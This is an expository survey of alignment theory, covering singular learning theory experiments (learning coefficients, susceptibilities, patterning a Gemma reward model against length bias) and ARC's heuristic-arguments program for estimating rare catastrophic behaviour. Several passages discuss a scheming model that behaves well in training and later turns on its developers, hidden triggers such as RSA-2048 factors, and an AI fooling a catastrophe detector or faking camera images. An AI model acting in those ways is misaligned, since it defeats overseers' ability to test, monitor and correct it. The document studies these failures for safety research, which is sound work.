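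Joar Skalse, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, published the best-developed criticism of the theory, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, in 2023. He sets aside the objection about Bayesian sampling because he thinks gradient descent is quite similar to it in practice. One reply under the post disagrees, pointing out that networks trained on modular addition, in which sums wrap around as on a clock, sometimes memorize the answers instead of learning the general rule. Skalse himself objects that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalize, or do well on examples outside their training data.

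He argues that a low coefficient need not mean a simple function. His example is a learner that fits polynomials, in which the amount of x⁴ is the product of five parameters while the constant term is a single parameter. By his reckoning, this learner satisfies the theory's assumptions but favors a complicated curve over a simple one that fits the same data. Lau and colleagues give a neater example in their response to him. In it, a model with one weight w computes w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is a very simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 0 the model computes the lookup table, and its squared error rises only as w¹⁶, so the coefficient is 1/16. Near w = 1 it computes the simple function, and the coefficient is 1/2. The Bayesian learner is biased toward the lookup table because its coefficient is lower.

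The two sides ended up agreeing on most of this. Daniel Murfet, one of Lau's co-authors, replied by separating two questions. The first is how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can generalize at all, which he thinks the theory comes close to answering. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize on real data. He accepted that the theory has no deep answer to the second question, and that some people had come away believing it did. Skalse thinks low coefficients almost certainly go with simplicity in neural networks, but he doesn't think the mathematics establishes that connection. He also thinks the theory may well help explain sudden changes during training.

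Skalse seems to be right about this, which limits what we can conclude from an estimate. A low coefficient means that a solution is easy for this particular network to specify. It doesn't mean that a person would call the solution simple, let alone safe, and at present we can only find that out by experiment.

### A formula for unlimited data

The free energy formula becomes exact as n goes to infinity while the network stays the same size. Real networks have very many weights and finite data. Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that, in the worst case, the amount of data needed to guarantee the formula grows exponentially with some power of the number of weights. He also points out that the flatness has to be exact, because almost any small imperfection in the loss turns a flat direction into a curved one and restores the textbook coefficient.

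For example, suppose the loss is w⁴ + 0.0001w². Very close to w = 0, the second term is larger, so the true coefficient is 1/2. With a million training examples, however, the noisy steps move w far enough from 0 that the first term dominates, and the estimator gives about 0.25. It would approach 1/2 only with tens of billions of examples.

In this example the estimate is arguably more useful than the true coefficient, because it describes the loss at the scale that the data can resolve. Vaintrob similarly considers many of the published measurements very good, but would call them thermodynamics rather than confirmations of singular learning theory. The estimate corresponds to what physicists call a heat capacity, and it can be informative even if it doesn't come from an exact singularity.

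The theory works best when directions divide cleanly into ones that matter and ones that don't. Vaintrob's more damaging point is that the strengths of the directions in trained weight matrices tend to fall off gradually, with no gap, and he reports that the theory's prediction then fails even as a rough approximation. Ji and colleagues found something similar in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights. They used the curvature of the loss to calculate how the estimate changes as the multiplier, n/log n in the usual procedure, increases. The estimate kept growing, by a factor of about 16 for a hundredfold increase in the multiplier, whereas a true coefficient would level off. It grew because there was no gap in the curvatures.

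### Dependence on the settings

The true value is unknown for any realistic network, so nobody can confirm that a given step size, pull and chain length are right. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) narrows the choice by first finding settings that reproduce the known values of a deep linear network. This is sensible, but settings that work for one network may not work for another. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) warns that its own checks on the settings don't prove that the sampler has converged in a neural network.

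Lau and colleagues respond by comparing estimates. They keep the settings fixed, vary one thing, such as the stage of training, and check whether the estimate rises or falls. Some evidence supports this approach. When Ji and colleagues averaged over only the final steps instead of all of them, the estimates typically almost doubled, but the ranking of the model's components barely changed (correlation 0.994).

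Fixed settings don't help if the samples are too far from the trained weights, as Ji and colleagues found when they ran SGLD with standard settings on Pythia-1B, measuring the loss on a bracket-matching task. In all 24 combinations of network part and training stage, the weights moved so far that the model's predictions were no longer intact. The estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24, although a true coefficient can't be negative. The pull back toward the trained weights was too weak. With γ = 100, a weight that the loss doesn't constrain eventually spreads out by about 0.1 in either direction, roughly four times the size of a typical weight in this model. Keeping the weights close enough would have required a γ of about 700,000, and at that strength the loss no longer affects where the weights go.

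The negative estimates are partly due to the task. Pythia-1B learned from general text, so its weights are not at a minimum for bracket matching, and the noisy steps could lower the loss. The excessive movement is a more serious problem. Ji and colleagues avoided it by drawing random changes to the weights directly and keeping only those that preserved the model's predictions. Within that region the loss was almost perfectly bowl-shaped. Terms like w⁴ typically changed the estimate by about 0.03% at the strongest setting where they could check, so nearly all of the estimate came from ordinary curvature, which statisticians could measure long before Watanabe. This is one model on one artificial task, and the samplers that did best on deep linear networks might do better here. But if the result holds more widely, singularities contribute very little to local estimates in large language models.

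## Singular learning theory: what the measurements have been used for

Although these doubts are unsettled, researchers use the local learning coefficient, and the noisy sampling used to estimate it, to track how networks learn and, more recently, to change what they learn.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that this matters for alignment because most alignment techniques, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, shape a network's internal algorithms only through its training data. Developers choose the data and test the network's behavior, but they understand little about how the data produces that behavior.

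Training on perfect data might still produce the wrong behavior. Suppose a developer writes thousands of pages of specifications, and the intended behavior fits them best. A shortcut that ignores the rarer exceptions fits slightly worse but may have a much lower learning coefficient. With too little data, the shortcut would then have the lower free energy, and training could end there if gradient descent also tends toward low free energy.

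The argument therefore depends on the claims that data shapes internal structure, that structure shapes behavior outside training, and that gradient descent favors simple solutions roughly as a Bayesian learner does. Each claim has some experimental support, mostly from very small networks.

### Watching structure form

The early experiments followed a language model with about 3 million weights through 50,000 training steps. The model had two layers of eight attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier words to use. Such models first learn which word tends to follow which, then longer phrases, and later induction, or continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues used the estimated coefficient to mark these stages. George Wang and colleagues then estimated it for one head at a time, holding the other weights fixed, and tracked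 how the heads specialized. They also used this refined coefficient to find a previously unknown circuit for multigrams, groups of tokens that often occur together.

In another experiment that bears on the third claim, Liam Carroll and colleagues trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in their input. As Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe it, training first approached a general solution with a low estimated coefficient, then settled on a memorized one with a higher coefficient. A Bayesian learner would also move from the first solution to the second as its data grew. The match is suggestive, but other theories also predict that networks learn simple things first.

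### Susceptibilities

A susceptibility measures how much some property of a network would change if one training example counted slightly more. The property, or observable, can be any number that depends on the weights, such as the loss on a set of test questions. Retraining the network for every example would take far too much compute, so researchers estimate the change from a single trained network.

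1. Make many slightly altered copies of the network, using the same noisy steps as for the coefficient.
2. For each copy, record the observable φ and the loss ℓ on the example in question.
3. Subtract the copy's average training loss L from ℓ, and calculate how this difference varies together with φ across the copies.
4. Reverse the sign. The susceptibility is χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L), where Cov is the covariance.

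Giving an example more weight makes copies that do badly on it less probable. If those copies also have a high φ, the average φ falls. Suppose that in half the copies ℓ − L is 0.1 above its average and φ is 0.2 above its average, while in the other half both are below average by the same amounts. The covariance is 0.02 and the susceptibility is −0.02, so extra weight on this example lowers the average φ.

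Statisticians have long used influence functions for a similar purpose, to estimate how a model's predictions depend on single training examples, usually from the curvature of the loss. Researchers at Timaeus have developed a Bayesian version that replaces the curvature with a covariance over noisy copies of the model, which is almost the same quantity as a susceptibility. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* applies this version during training, in a toy model and in language models. It argues that one example's influence on another can change, and even reverse, as the network passes through its stages.

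*Structural Inference* (2025) introduced susceptibilities and measured them for each attention head of the 3-million-weight transformer. The pattern of responses separated groups of heads whose functions researchers already knew, which was a good first check of the method.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the method to look for unknown structure. They grouped tokens by susceptibility in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights, and found 510 interpretable clusters, ranging from grammatical patterns to code and mathematical notation. Half matched features found by sparse autoencoders, a standard tool that splits a network's internal signals into separate parts. The agreement suggests that the clusters are not just sampling noise, but it provides little evidence about the other half, which might be structure that autoencoders miss or might have no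 role in the network's computation.

According to Levine, researchers have since used related estimators to find tens of thousands of candidate structures in a billion-parameter language model, though he describes the validation of work on training stages as preliminary. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* applies the idea outside language, and *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) applies it to idealized computers whose programs researchers know exactly.

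### Choosing data to produce a structure

Patterning runs this calculation backward. A researcher decides how the observables should change, then works out which change to the data would produce that. The susceptibilities form a table χ with a row for each observable and a column for each training example. For small changes, dμ = χ dh up to a constant factor, where dh lists the changes in the examples' weights and dμ the resulting changes in the observables. There are usually far more examples than observables, so many choices of dh give the same dμ. Patterning takes the one with the smallest sum of squares, and the researcher retrains the network on the reweighted data.

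Suppose a researcher wants to lower one observable by 1, using two examples with susceptibilities of 3 and −4. Patterning reduces the first example's weight by 0.12 and raises the second's by 0.16, because 3 × (−0.12) + (−4) × 0.16 = −1. Raising only the second by 0.25 would also work, but it is a larger change when measured by the sum of squares (0.0625 instead of 0.04).

In *Patterning*, George Wang and Daniel Murfet first tried this on the induction circuit of the 3-million-weight transformer. They used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely tied to the circuit, then trained four models with these tokens at each of four weightings: zero, one, two and four times the usual amount. The circuit almost never formed at zero. It formed sooner at two and four, and the models at four often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

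These results support the claim that data shapes structure, but they are a weak test of the theory, because anyone who knows what induction is could guess that removing the tokens it helps predict would prevent it. The method found those tokens without a list of repeated phrases, though a person still had to recognize what the tokens had in common.

In their second, more demanding experiment, transformers learned to judge whether strings of parentheses were correctly nested. The training data left out every string like "))((", which has equal numbers of each symbol but in the wrong order, so two rules fit the data perfectly, one that checks the nesting and one that only counts the symbols. Earlier work had found that most networks learned to count, while some learned to check the nesting.

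Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks that ranged from those that only counted parentheses to those that reliably checked nesting. Some training strings raised the learning coefficient of the nesting solution much more than that of the counting solution. These were typically nested strings with two extra closing parentheses at the end. Adding more of them to the training data should therefore favor counting, even though both rules reject them. All 100 networks trained with the added strings learned to count, and their average accuracy on the left-out strings was 0.4%, compared with 31% for networks trained on the original data.

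A second kind of string was supposed to favor nesting by making counting more complex. Average accuracy rose to 50%, but the estimated coefficients fell instead of rising, and they fell most for the nesting solution. The intervention had worked for a different reason than predicted. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a calculation that assumes small changes.

This is the best evidence that structure shapes behavior outside training, because the two kinds of network agree on all the training data and disagree elsewhere. For patterning to work, the researchers had to know both candidate algorithms and have working examples of each. But nobody has a model known to be aligned that could serve as the example of a good solution.

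### An agent that heads for the corner

Reinforcement learning needs its own theory because the agent's actions affect the data it learns from. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the free energy formula for this case, with regret in place of loss. Regret is the amount by which an agent's average reward falls short of the best possible. The proof assumes that no episode earns more than the best policy would earn on average from the same start, which is true when the environment is deterministic.

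One test of the theory used a simulated mouse in a grid of 11 by 11 open squares. The mouse earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and a larger one for reaching it quickly. The cheese was in the top-left corner in a sizable minority of training episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The mouse's policy, a network with 15 convolutional layers, developed in stages. At first the mouse moved up or left at random. Later it headed for the top-left corner and ate the cheese only if it could do so on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese.

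The theory predicted that the coefficient would rise at each transition, as regret fell. Across 25 runs, the coefficient averaged about 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. The corner-seeking stage is a small example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that fits most of its training but is not the one its designers intended. Elliott and colleagues note that the mouse would have been misaligned in this sense if training had stopped at that stage.

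The averages also show how long an idealized Bayesian learner might stay with the wrong goal. If heading for the corner reduced reward by only 0.01 per episode, a coefficient gap of about 203 would keep the learner at that policy for roughly 250,000 episodes. Elliott and colleagues call the exact relation between gradient descent and their theory an open challenge.

### Correcting a reward model

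The application closest to current alignment practice is to reward models, networks that score a language model's answers in place of human judges. Many favor long, heavily formatted answers, and a language model trained on their scores can exploit this bias. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Elizabeth Donoway and Murfet tried to remove it from a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, which has 9 billion weights.

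The researchers used RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. The longer or more elaborately formatted answer is the better one in its Easy comparisons and the worse one in its Hard comparisons. The researchers calculated how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons, then reweighted the pairs to improve Hard at the expense of Easy. For the pairs given a negative weight, about 5% of the total, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They then retrained the model.

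| Accuracy, average of five runs | Original data | Three-part target | Fifteen-part target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2, a separate test | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

With the three-part target, Hard accuracy rose from below chance to somewhat above it. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the model relied less on style without becoming a better judge. Reweighting by length alone did much worse, which suggests that the susceptibilities held information beyond answer length.

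Patterning had one bad side effect, a 44-point drop in Easy accuracy on harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The researchers suspected 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. Patterning had sharply reduced the weight of these pairs, apparently treating them as examples of length bias. Restoring their normal weight reduced the drop to 13 points. This diagnosis may be the most useful part of the study for safety work, because the researchers traced an unwanted behavior to particular data and confirmed the cause by retraining. The fifteen-part target, which treats each subject area separately, avoided most of the drop but lowered the RewardBench 2 score more.

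The weights also worked on other models without recalculation. They raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and by 13.6 in the 27-billion version, but by only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture.

RM-Bench both defined the target and measured success, and the researchers consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark was a fully independent test. The study also lacks the middle step of the argument for alignment, because the researchers did not identify the internal structure that produced the bias or show that this structure had changed. Their observables were test losses, which describe behavior.

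### Objections and replies

One objection is that a developer can use a theory of structure to decide when to intervene, but not what to aim for. Patterning partly answers this by turning a target into specific changes to the data, but the target still has to come from somewhere else. Style bias is relatively easy to specify because a benchmark can vary an answer's style while keeping its content fixed. *Patterning in Practice* acknowledges that sycophancy and reward hacking will be harder to specify because they are more entangled with real quality. It proposes refining targets as side effects appear, as the researchers did with the safety questions. This should help with failures that somebody notices, but it is much less promising for a model that behaves well whenever someone is testing it.

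Simpler tools may also find the same structure. Ji and colleagues tested this in Pythia-1B, where they identified 26 of the model's 144 components as a bracket-matching circuit by intervening on components and observing the effect, without using singular learning theory. At the end of training, ranking the 144 components by estimated learning coefficient gave a similar order to ranking them by the effect of removing them, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where they had not identified the circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

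Ji and colleagues also compared changes between 154 saved stages of training. Changes in the total curvature of the loss tracked changes in a component's importance, with a typical correlation of 0.51, but much of this came from a trend that the whole model shared. The correlation was 0.97 for a more direct measure, which records how much the model's predictions change when a component's output is scaled slightly up or down. Once they took this measure into account, curvature added almost nothing. The high correlation is unsurprising, since scaling an output down is a mild form of removing it, but it means that researchers can find out when a component starts to matter without using singular learning theory.

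The obvious alternative to patterning for choosing data is ordinary influence functions, which other researchers have already applied to reward models. Defenders of patterning say it avoids the curvature approximations these functions need, and can target a network's internal structure as well as its outputs. *Patterning in Practice* compares its method with length-based reweighting and with SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features while the model runs, but not with ordinary influence functions. That comparison would show whether the Bayesian version is worth the computing time, which was about 2,000 hours on high-end chips before any retraining. SteerRM needs no training and gained up to 13.2 points on Hard with other reward models, close to patterning's 14.2.

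Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer two broader objections. Some people think trial and error will be enough. The paper replies that early steam engines came from tinkering, but engineers needed thermodynamics once they pushed engines to dangerous pressures. This supports having some theory of learning, though not necessarily singular learning theory. Others think networks are too complicated to understand. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that sparse autoencoders have already found interpretable structure in large models, but they concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may still be out of reach.

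None of these studies reports a frontier model developer relying on the method. *Patterning in Practice* says that industry still deals with style bias mainly by collecting and curating preference data. This can work very well, as a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 93.5% on Hard after training on a dataset of 40 million pairs. Patterning could still be useful where more data is too expensive, or alongside curation.

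### The program's scores

Singular learning theory scores 2 on each of empirical contact, modest scope and closeness to real training. Nearly all the evidence falls within three years of Timaeus's start, the same window used for past formalisms.

The score for empirical contact rests mainly on the parentheses and gridworld experiments, which tested predictions that could have failed. One prediction did fail, when the coefficients moved in the wrong direction. The reward-model study is large enough for a score of 3, but the program's own researchers ran it. Ji and colleagues are outsiders, but they tested a different claim on a single artificial task.

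The program ambitiously aims to control how networks generalize, but people can use parts of it now. The reward-model study didn't require a finished theory of deep learning, and Ji and colleagues used the coefficient without adopting the program's goals. The coefficient would earn a 3 for scope if it were clearly useful by itself, but that is doubtful while more direct measurements work better for the same purpose.

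Closeness is the hardest trait to score. The experiments alone would justify a 3, since the networks are real and the Gemma reward model used a standard training objective. But the theorems describe a Bayesian learner, which would justify a 1. The score is 2 because applying the theorems to gradient descent still takes work, and at present only experiments can show whether they carry over.

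## Heuristic arguments: predicting a network's behavior without sampling

Singular learning theory can measure how simple a network's solution is, but not how likely the network is to do something catastrophic. ARC's researchers want to calculate that probability with heuristic arguments. The obvious method, Monte Carlo sampling, runs the model on many random inputs and counts the catastrophes, but it fails when catastrophes are rare. If one input in 10¹⁸ causes a catastrophe, a developer who runs a million tests per second would wait about 32,000 years on average to see the first.

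A failure that rare may still matter, because inputs that almost never occur in testing may become common later. In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), Eric Neyman describes a way to train against such failures in advance. A detector, perhaps a group of AI models that examine each output at length, labels outputs as catastrophic or not. One algorithm searches for kinds of input that make catastrophes more likely, while another adjusts the model to make them less likely. Both rely on estimates of whether a small change has raised or lowered the probability of a catastrophe, so neither can make progress if sampling gives zero before and after every change.

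Knowing the network's structure can reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose the detector labels an output catastrophic only when three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and the three are independent, so the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Neyman calculates that estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, instead of about 10¹⁸ for direct sampling. The result is rough, because a million samples contain only one case of each condition on average. With a hundred times as many samples, each estimate would typically be within about 10% of the true probability, and the total would still be far below 10¹⁸.

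The calculation depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians often multiply probabilities without knowing whether the events are independent. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the rule behind this habit. Someone who knows nothing about how X and Y are related estimates the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y, and revises the estimate if they later notice a connection.

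The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so assuming that x and x + 2 are independently prime predicts about N/(ln N)² twin pairs. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together with the other known corrections, this raises the estimate by about 30%. The independence assumption can also fail completely. It predicts the same number of prime pairs of the form x and x + 1, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

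The main difference between a heuristic argument and a proof is that further arguments can revise a heuristic estimate, while one valid proof settles a question. A program that checks proofs gives no verdict until it receives one. Christiano and colleagues want a heuristic estimator, a program that always gives a best guess and revises it as people supply more arguments. For example, suppose each letter in "(a and b) and (b and c)" is true half the time. The default guess for the whole expression is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. When someone points out that b appears twice, the estimate should rise to the correct value, 1/8.

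A valid argument can also make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, with no reason to favor either value, so the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has moved the estimate away from it. Someone who chose which arguments to present could therefore skew the estimate.

Christiano and colleagues listed six properties a good estimator should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, but they knew of no estimator with all six. Their best attempt often gave probabilities below 0 or above 1.

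### A narrower goal

ARC's aims were very broad at this stage. It wanted a formal language for heuristic arguments across mathematics but had no standard for when a method was good enough. It also wanted to make models report facts that they represent internally but don't reveal in their outputs. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes how hard it was to turn that idea into experiments on current models.

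In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted the narrower goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same computing time. Researchers can test whether a method meets this goal for a particular kind of network by running the method and sampling for the same time, then comparing each result with an average over far more samples. ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd have opened a public challenge to improve on ARC's algorithms for networks with random weights.

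ARC calls the general claim the "matching sampling principle". Averaging 1/ε² random runs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the network's output. For a behavior that occurs half the time, the variance is 1/4, so 10,000 runs (ε = 0.01) give a typical error of half a percentage point.

To state the principle, let M_θ(c, x) be the output of a network with architecture M and weights θ, given an input in two parts, c and x. The principle claims that every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π whose length is at most a fixed multiple of the length of θ, such that for every ε:

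1. G takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
2. E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]], where E_c and E_x are averages over random c and x, and Var_x is the variance over x.
3. G is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

The input has two parts so that the explanation can't just contain the answer. In an earlier version, the estimator had to produce only one number per network, and the explanation could have included it. Now the estimator must give the average for a random c that isn't known in advance. If c is 100 bits long, it has about 10³⁰ possible values, too many for the explanation to list an average for each.

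Nobody has defined "mechanistic" precisely. ARC's working rule is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles seen behavior, whether in the whole network or in any part of it. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the estimator runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator must give 100/2ⁿ, which is almost 0 when n is large, unless the explanation provides a structural reason for the 1s. Neyman suggests as a rough test that mechanistic methods avoid random sampling, but the ARC overview allows them to choose at random which inputs to examine.

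The missing definition of "mechanistic" matters because ordinary sampling already meets the first two conditions, so only the third keeps the principle from being trivial. *Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, but it can't be one until someone defines that term. In practice, researchers can require a method to beat plain sampling, but more sophisticated sampling can also do that.

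The principle also doesn't guarantee useful estimates of very rare catastrophes. If the probability is 10⁻¹⁸ and there is time for a million runs, the second condition allows an error of about 10⁻¹², a million times the probability. An estimator that always returned 0 would pass. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on highly structured ones, as in the example with three conditions, but that claim needs separate evidence.

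ARC doesn't claim more in general because some facts have no structure behind them. Suppose a network gives a yes-or-no answer that depends on only 10 bits of its input and otherwise looks random. If the explanation identifies those bits, the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations and get the exact average, while 1,024 random samples would typically be off by 1.6 percentage points. With time for only 512 runs, the estimator has to treat the remaining combinations as evenly split, and would typically be off by 1.1 points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples.

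### Why explanations might exist

ARC expects short explanations to exist because of the no-coincidence principle. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason behind it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, we should be able to understand why. Christiano and colleagues sampled number theory conjectures from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems and estimated that they could find convincing heuristic arguments for more than 75% of them. They warn against taking this figure too seriously, partly because they were judging their own arguments.

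The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns a special case into a precise conjecture. It concerns reversible circuits, which scramble strings of 3n bits so that different inputs always give different outputs. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. When n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. A truly random scrambling would have about 1,024 such inputs on average, and the chance of having none is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

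ARC conjectures that every circuit with this property has a fairly short explanation that an efficient program can check, and that for 99% of random circuits the program would accept no explanation. Raising 99% to 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. ARC suspects that even if the conjecture is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. If someone refuted it, ARC might change direction.

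Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks with random weights. A coincidence in such a network is surprising only if the network's outputs are nearly independent. Dunbar and Aaronson find that wide, deep networks have this property exactly when the nonlinear function between layers averages to zero on normally distributed inputs. The popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, meets this condition only if researchers subtract about 0.4 from its output.

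The conjecture, if true, would be evidence that rare behaviors have detectable structure. If it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, including inside AI models. Neither result would settle what gradient descent produces, because the conjecture concerns random circuits and untrained networks.

### Finding the explanations

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so the "train and explain" version of the principle adds an explaining algorithm E. It runs alongside the training algorithm T and takes at most a fixed multiple of T's time. Both use the same random seed s, which determines the starting weights and the random choices of data, so E can follow training and record structure as it forms. T(s) gives the trained weights, E(s) gives the explanation, and the error bound must hold on average over s as well as c. If E takes as long as T, the total computing time doubles,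 which Neyman considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

ARC also proposes watching training as a way to deal with obfuscated weights. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to rewrite any program so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone obfuscated a network this way, analyzing the finished weights would be hopeless. The ARC overview argues that an observer could still note each new piece of structure as training adds it. But this wouldn't help with models whose training nobody monitored, including every model that exists today.

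David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that the explanations will ever be good enough. ARC recommends his critique, *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, to readers. In *Low Probability Estimation*, he imagines giving ChatGPT ten random words and asks for the probability that it writes at least 100 words ending with "I want to kill you". He thinks a reliable estimate is clearly impossible, because a reply could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways. ARC usually responded that its estimates only need to be as good as what the model knows. Matolcsi spent a year at ARC trying to understand what this meant and still couldn't explain it.

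The matching sampling principle replaces this vague standard with a precise one. It also requires one explanation to work for random questions about a network, so nobody has to decide in advance which behaviors to explain. But the new standard doesn't resolve Matolcsi's challenge, because an estimator can meet the standard while giving an uninformative answer about a rare event.

It is also unclear what an explanation would look like. The best guess in the ARC overview is some form of compression. Its example is AlphaZero, a system that learned board games such as Go by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules and the learning algorithm, plus a random seed, determines all of AlphaZero's weights, but running that program means repeating the training. A useful explanation might add a series of longer programs that run faster. Even Christiano doubts that explaining a network's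 behavior is about as easy as producing it by training.

A deliberately hidden trigger would be especially hard to handle. For example, a scheming model might behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Matolcsi points out that if developers construct a distribution of inputs without knowing the factors, it would give those factors almost no probability, so the estimated risk would be too small to train against. Neyman accepts that the search must include distributions nobody can feasibly sample from. This is possible in principle, since people can specify "the prime factors of RSA-2048" without knowing them, but Matolcsi knew of no proposed method for doing it.

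### Inputs from the real world

The principle averages over random bits, but a chatbot's inputs aren't random bits. Neyman suggests adding a generative model that turns random bits into realistic inputs. Someone would still have to train that model on real data, so the problem of modeling realistic inputs remains.

Matolcsi gives an example of what can go wrong. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three is 8 in a trillion. If they tend to occur in the same prompts, it could be as high as 1 in 5,000. The correlation depends on the people who write prompts, so the network's weights don't contain information about it unless the model has learned it.

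The ARC overview responds by treating the model and the world differently. Training has optimized the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimized the world this way. Researchers may therefore learn about the inputs from samples, as long as they analyze the model mechanistically. In the simplest case, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known width and an unknown mean. Researchers estimate the mean from samples, then calculate the network's average output over the whole curve. This is more accurate than averaging the network's outputs on the samples.

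The distinction is sensible, but it fails if someone poisons the data, as the overview acknowledges, or if the AI's own actions affect its later inputs. ARC has so far spent very little time on the problem.

### Good results for the wrong reasons

Even a perfect estimator would depend on the detector's ability to recognize a catastrophe, and a model more capable than the detector might fool it. The Alignment Research Center proposes mechanistic anomaly detection as a remedy. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the problem with a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. Researchers would first explain that the cameras normally show the diamond because it is there. They would then flag any case where the cameras showed it for a different reason, such as tampering.

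In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi objects that harmless events can be unusual too. If a robber attacks with a swarm of nanobots and the AI defeats them with its own, the diamond stays in the vault, but arguably not for the usual reason. Conversely, a betrayal might not count as unusual, because a scheming model may behave well in training to gain power and later turn on its developers for the same reason.

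ARC proposes to tell tampering from harmless novelty by checking what happens when some of the AI's actions are removed. If the AI was guarding the diamond honestly, the cameras might show an empty vault but would still agree with one another, whereas if it was faking the pictures, one camera might show the diamond while another didn't. Matolcsi finds the idea clever but gives a case where it fails. If an honest AI was also protecting the cameras from a robber, removing half its actions would let the robber fake some of the pictures, so the cameras would disagree.

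Nobody has a working algorithm for any of this. Michael Winer, who wrote the ARC overview, reports that nobody has even stated the idea as a well-defined conjecture. He can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. ARC has largely set the idea aside while it works on explaining why models perform well. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested existing detectors and found that some did well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Without a reliable detector, ARC could estimate how often an alarm would be raised, but not how many catastrophes would be missed.

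## Heuristic arguments: results on random and trained networks

ARC's strongest results are about networks before training, when their weights are random. ARC wants to predict the average output of such networks first, then move on to trained ones. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares this plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. In the inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder, researchers would adapt the method as training changes the weights.

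### Cumulant propagation

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. Each input is a list of independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Cumulant propagation calculates how the distribution of values changes from one layer to the next, without running the network on these inputs.

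Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' means, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness, both in single neurons and in groups of two or three. In a bell curve, every cumulant above the second order is zero, so the higher ones measure how the distribution differs from a bell curve.

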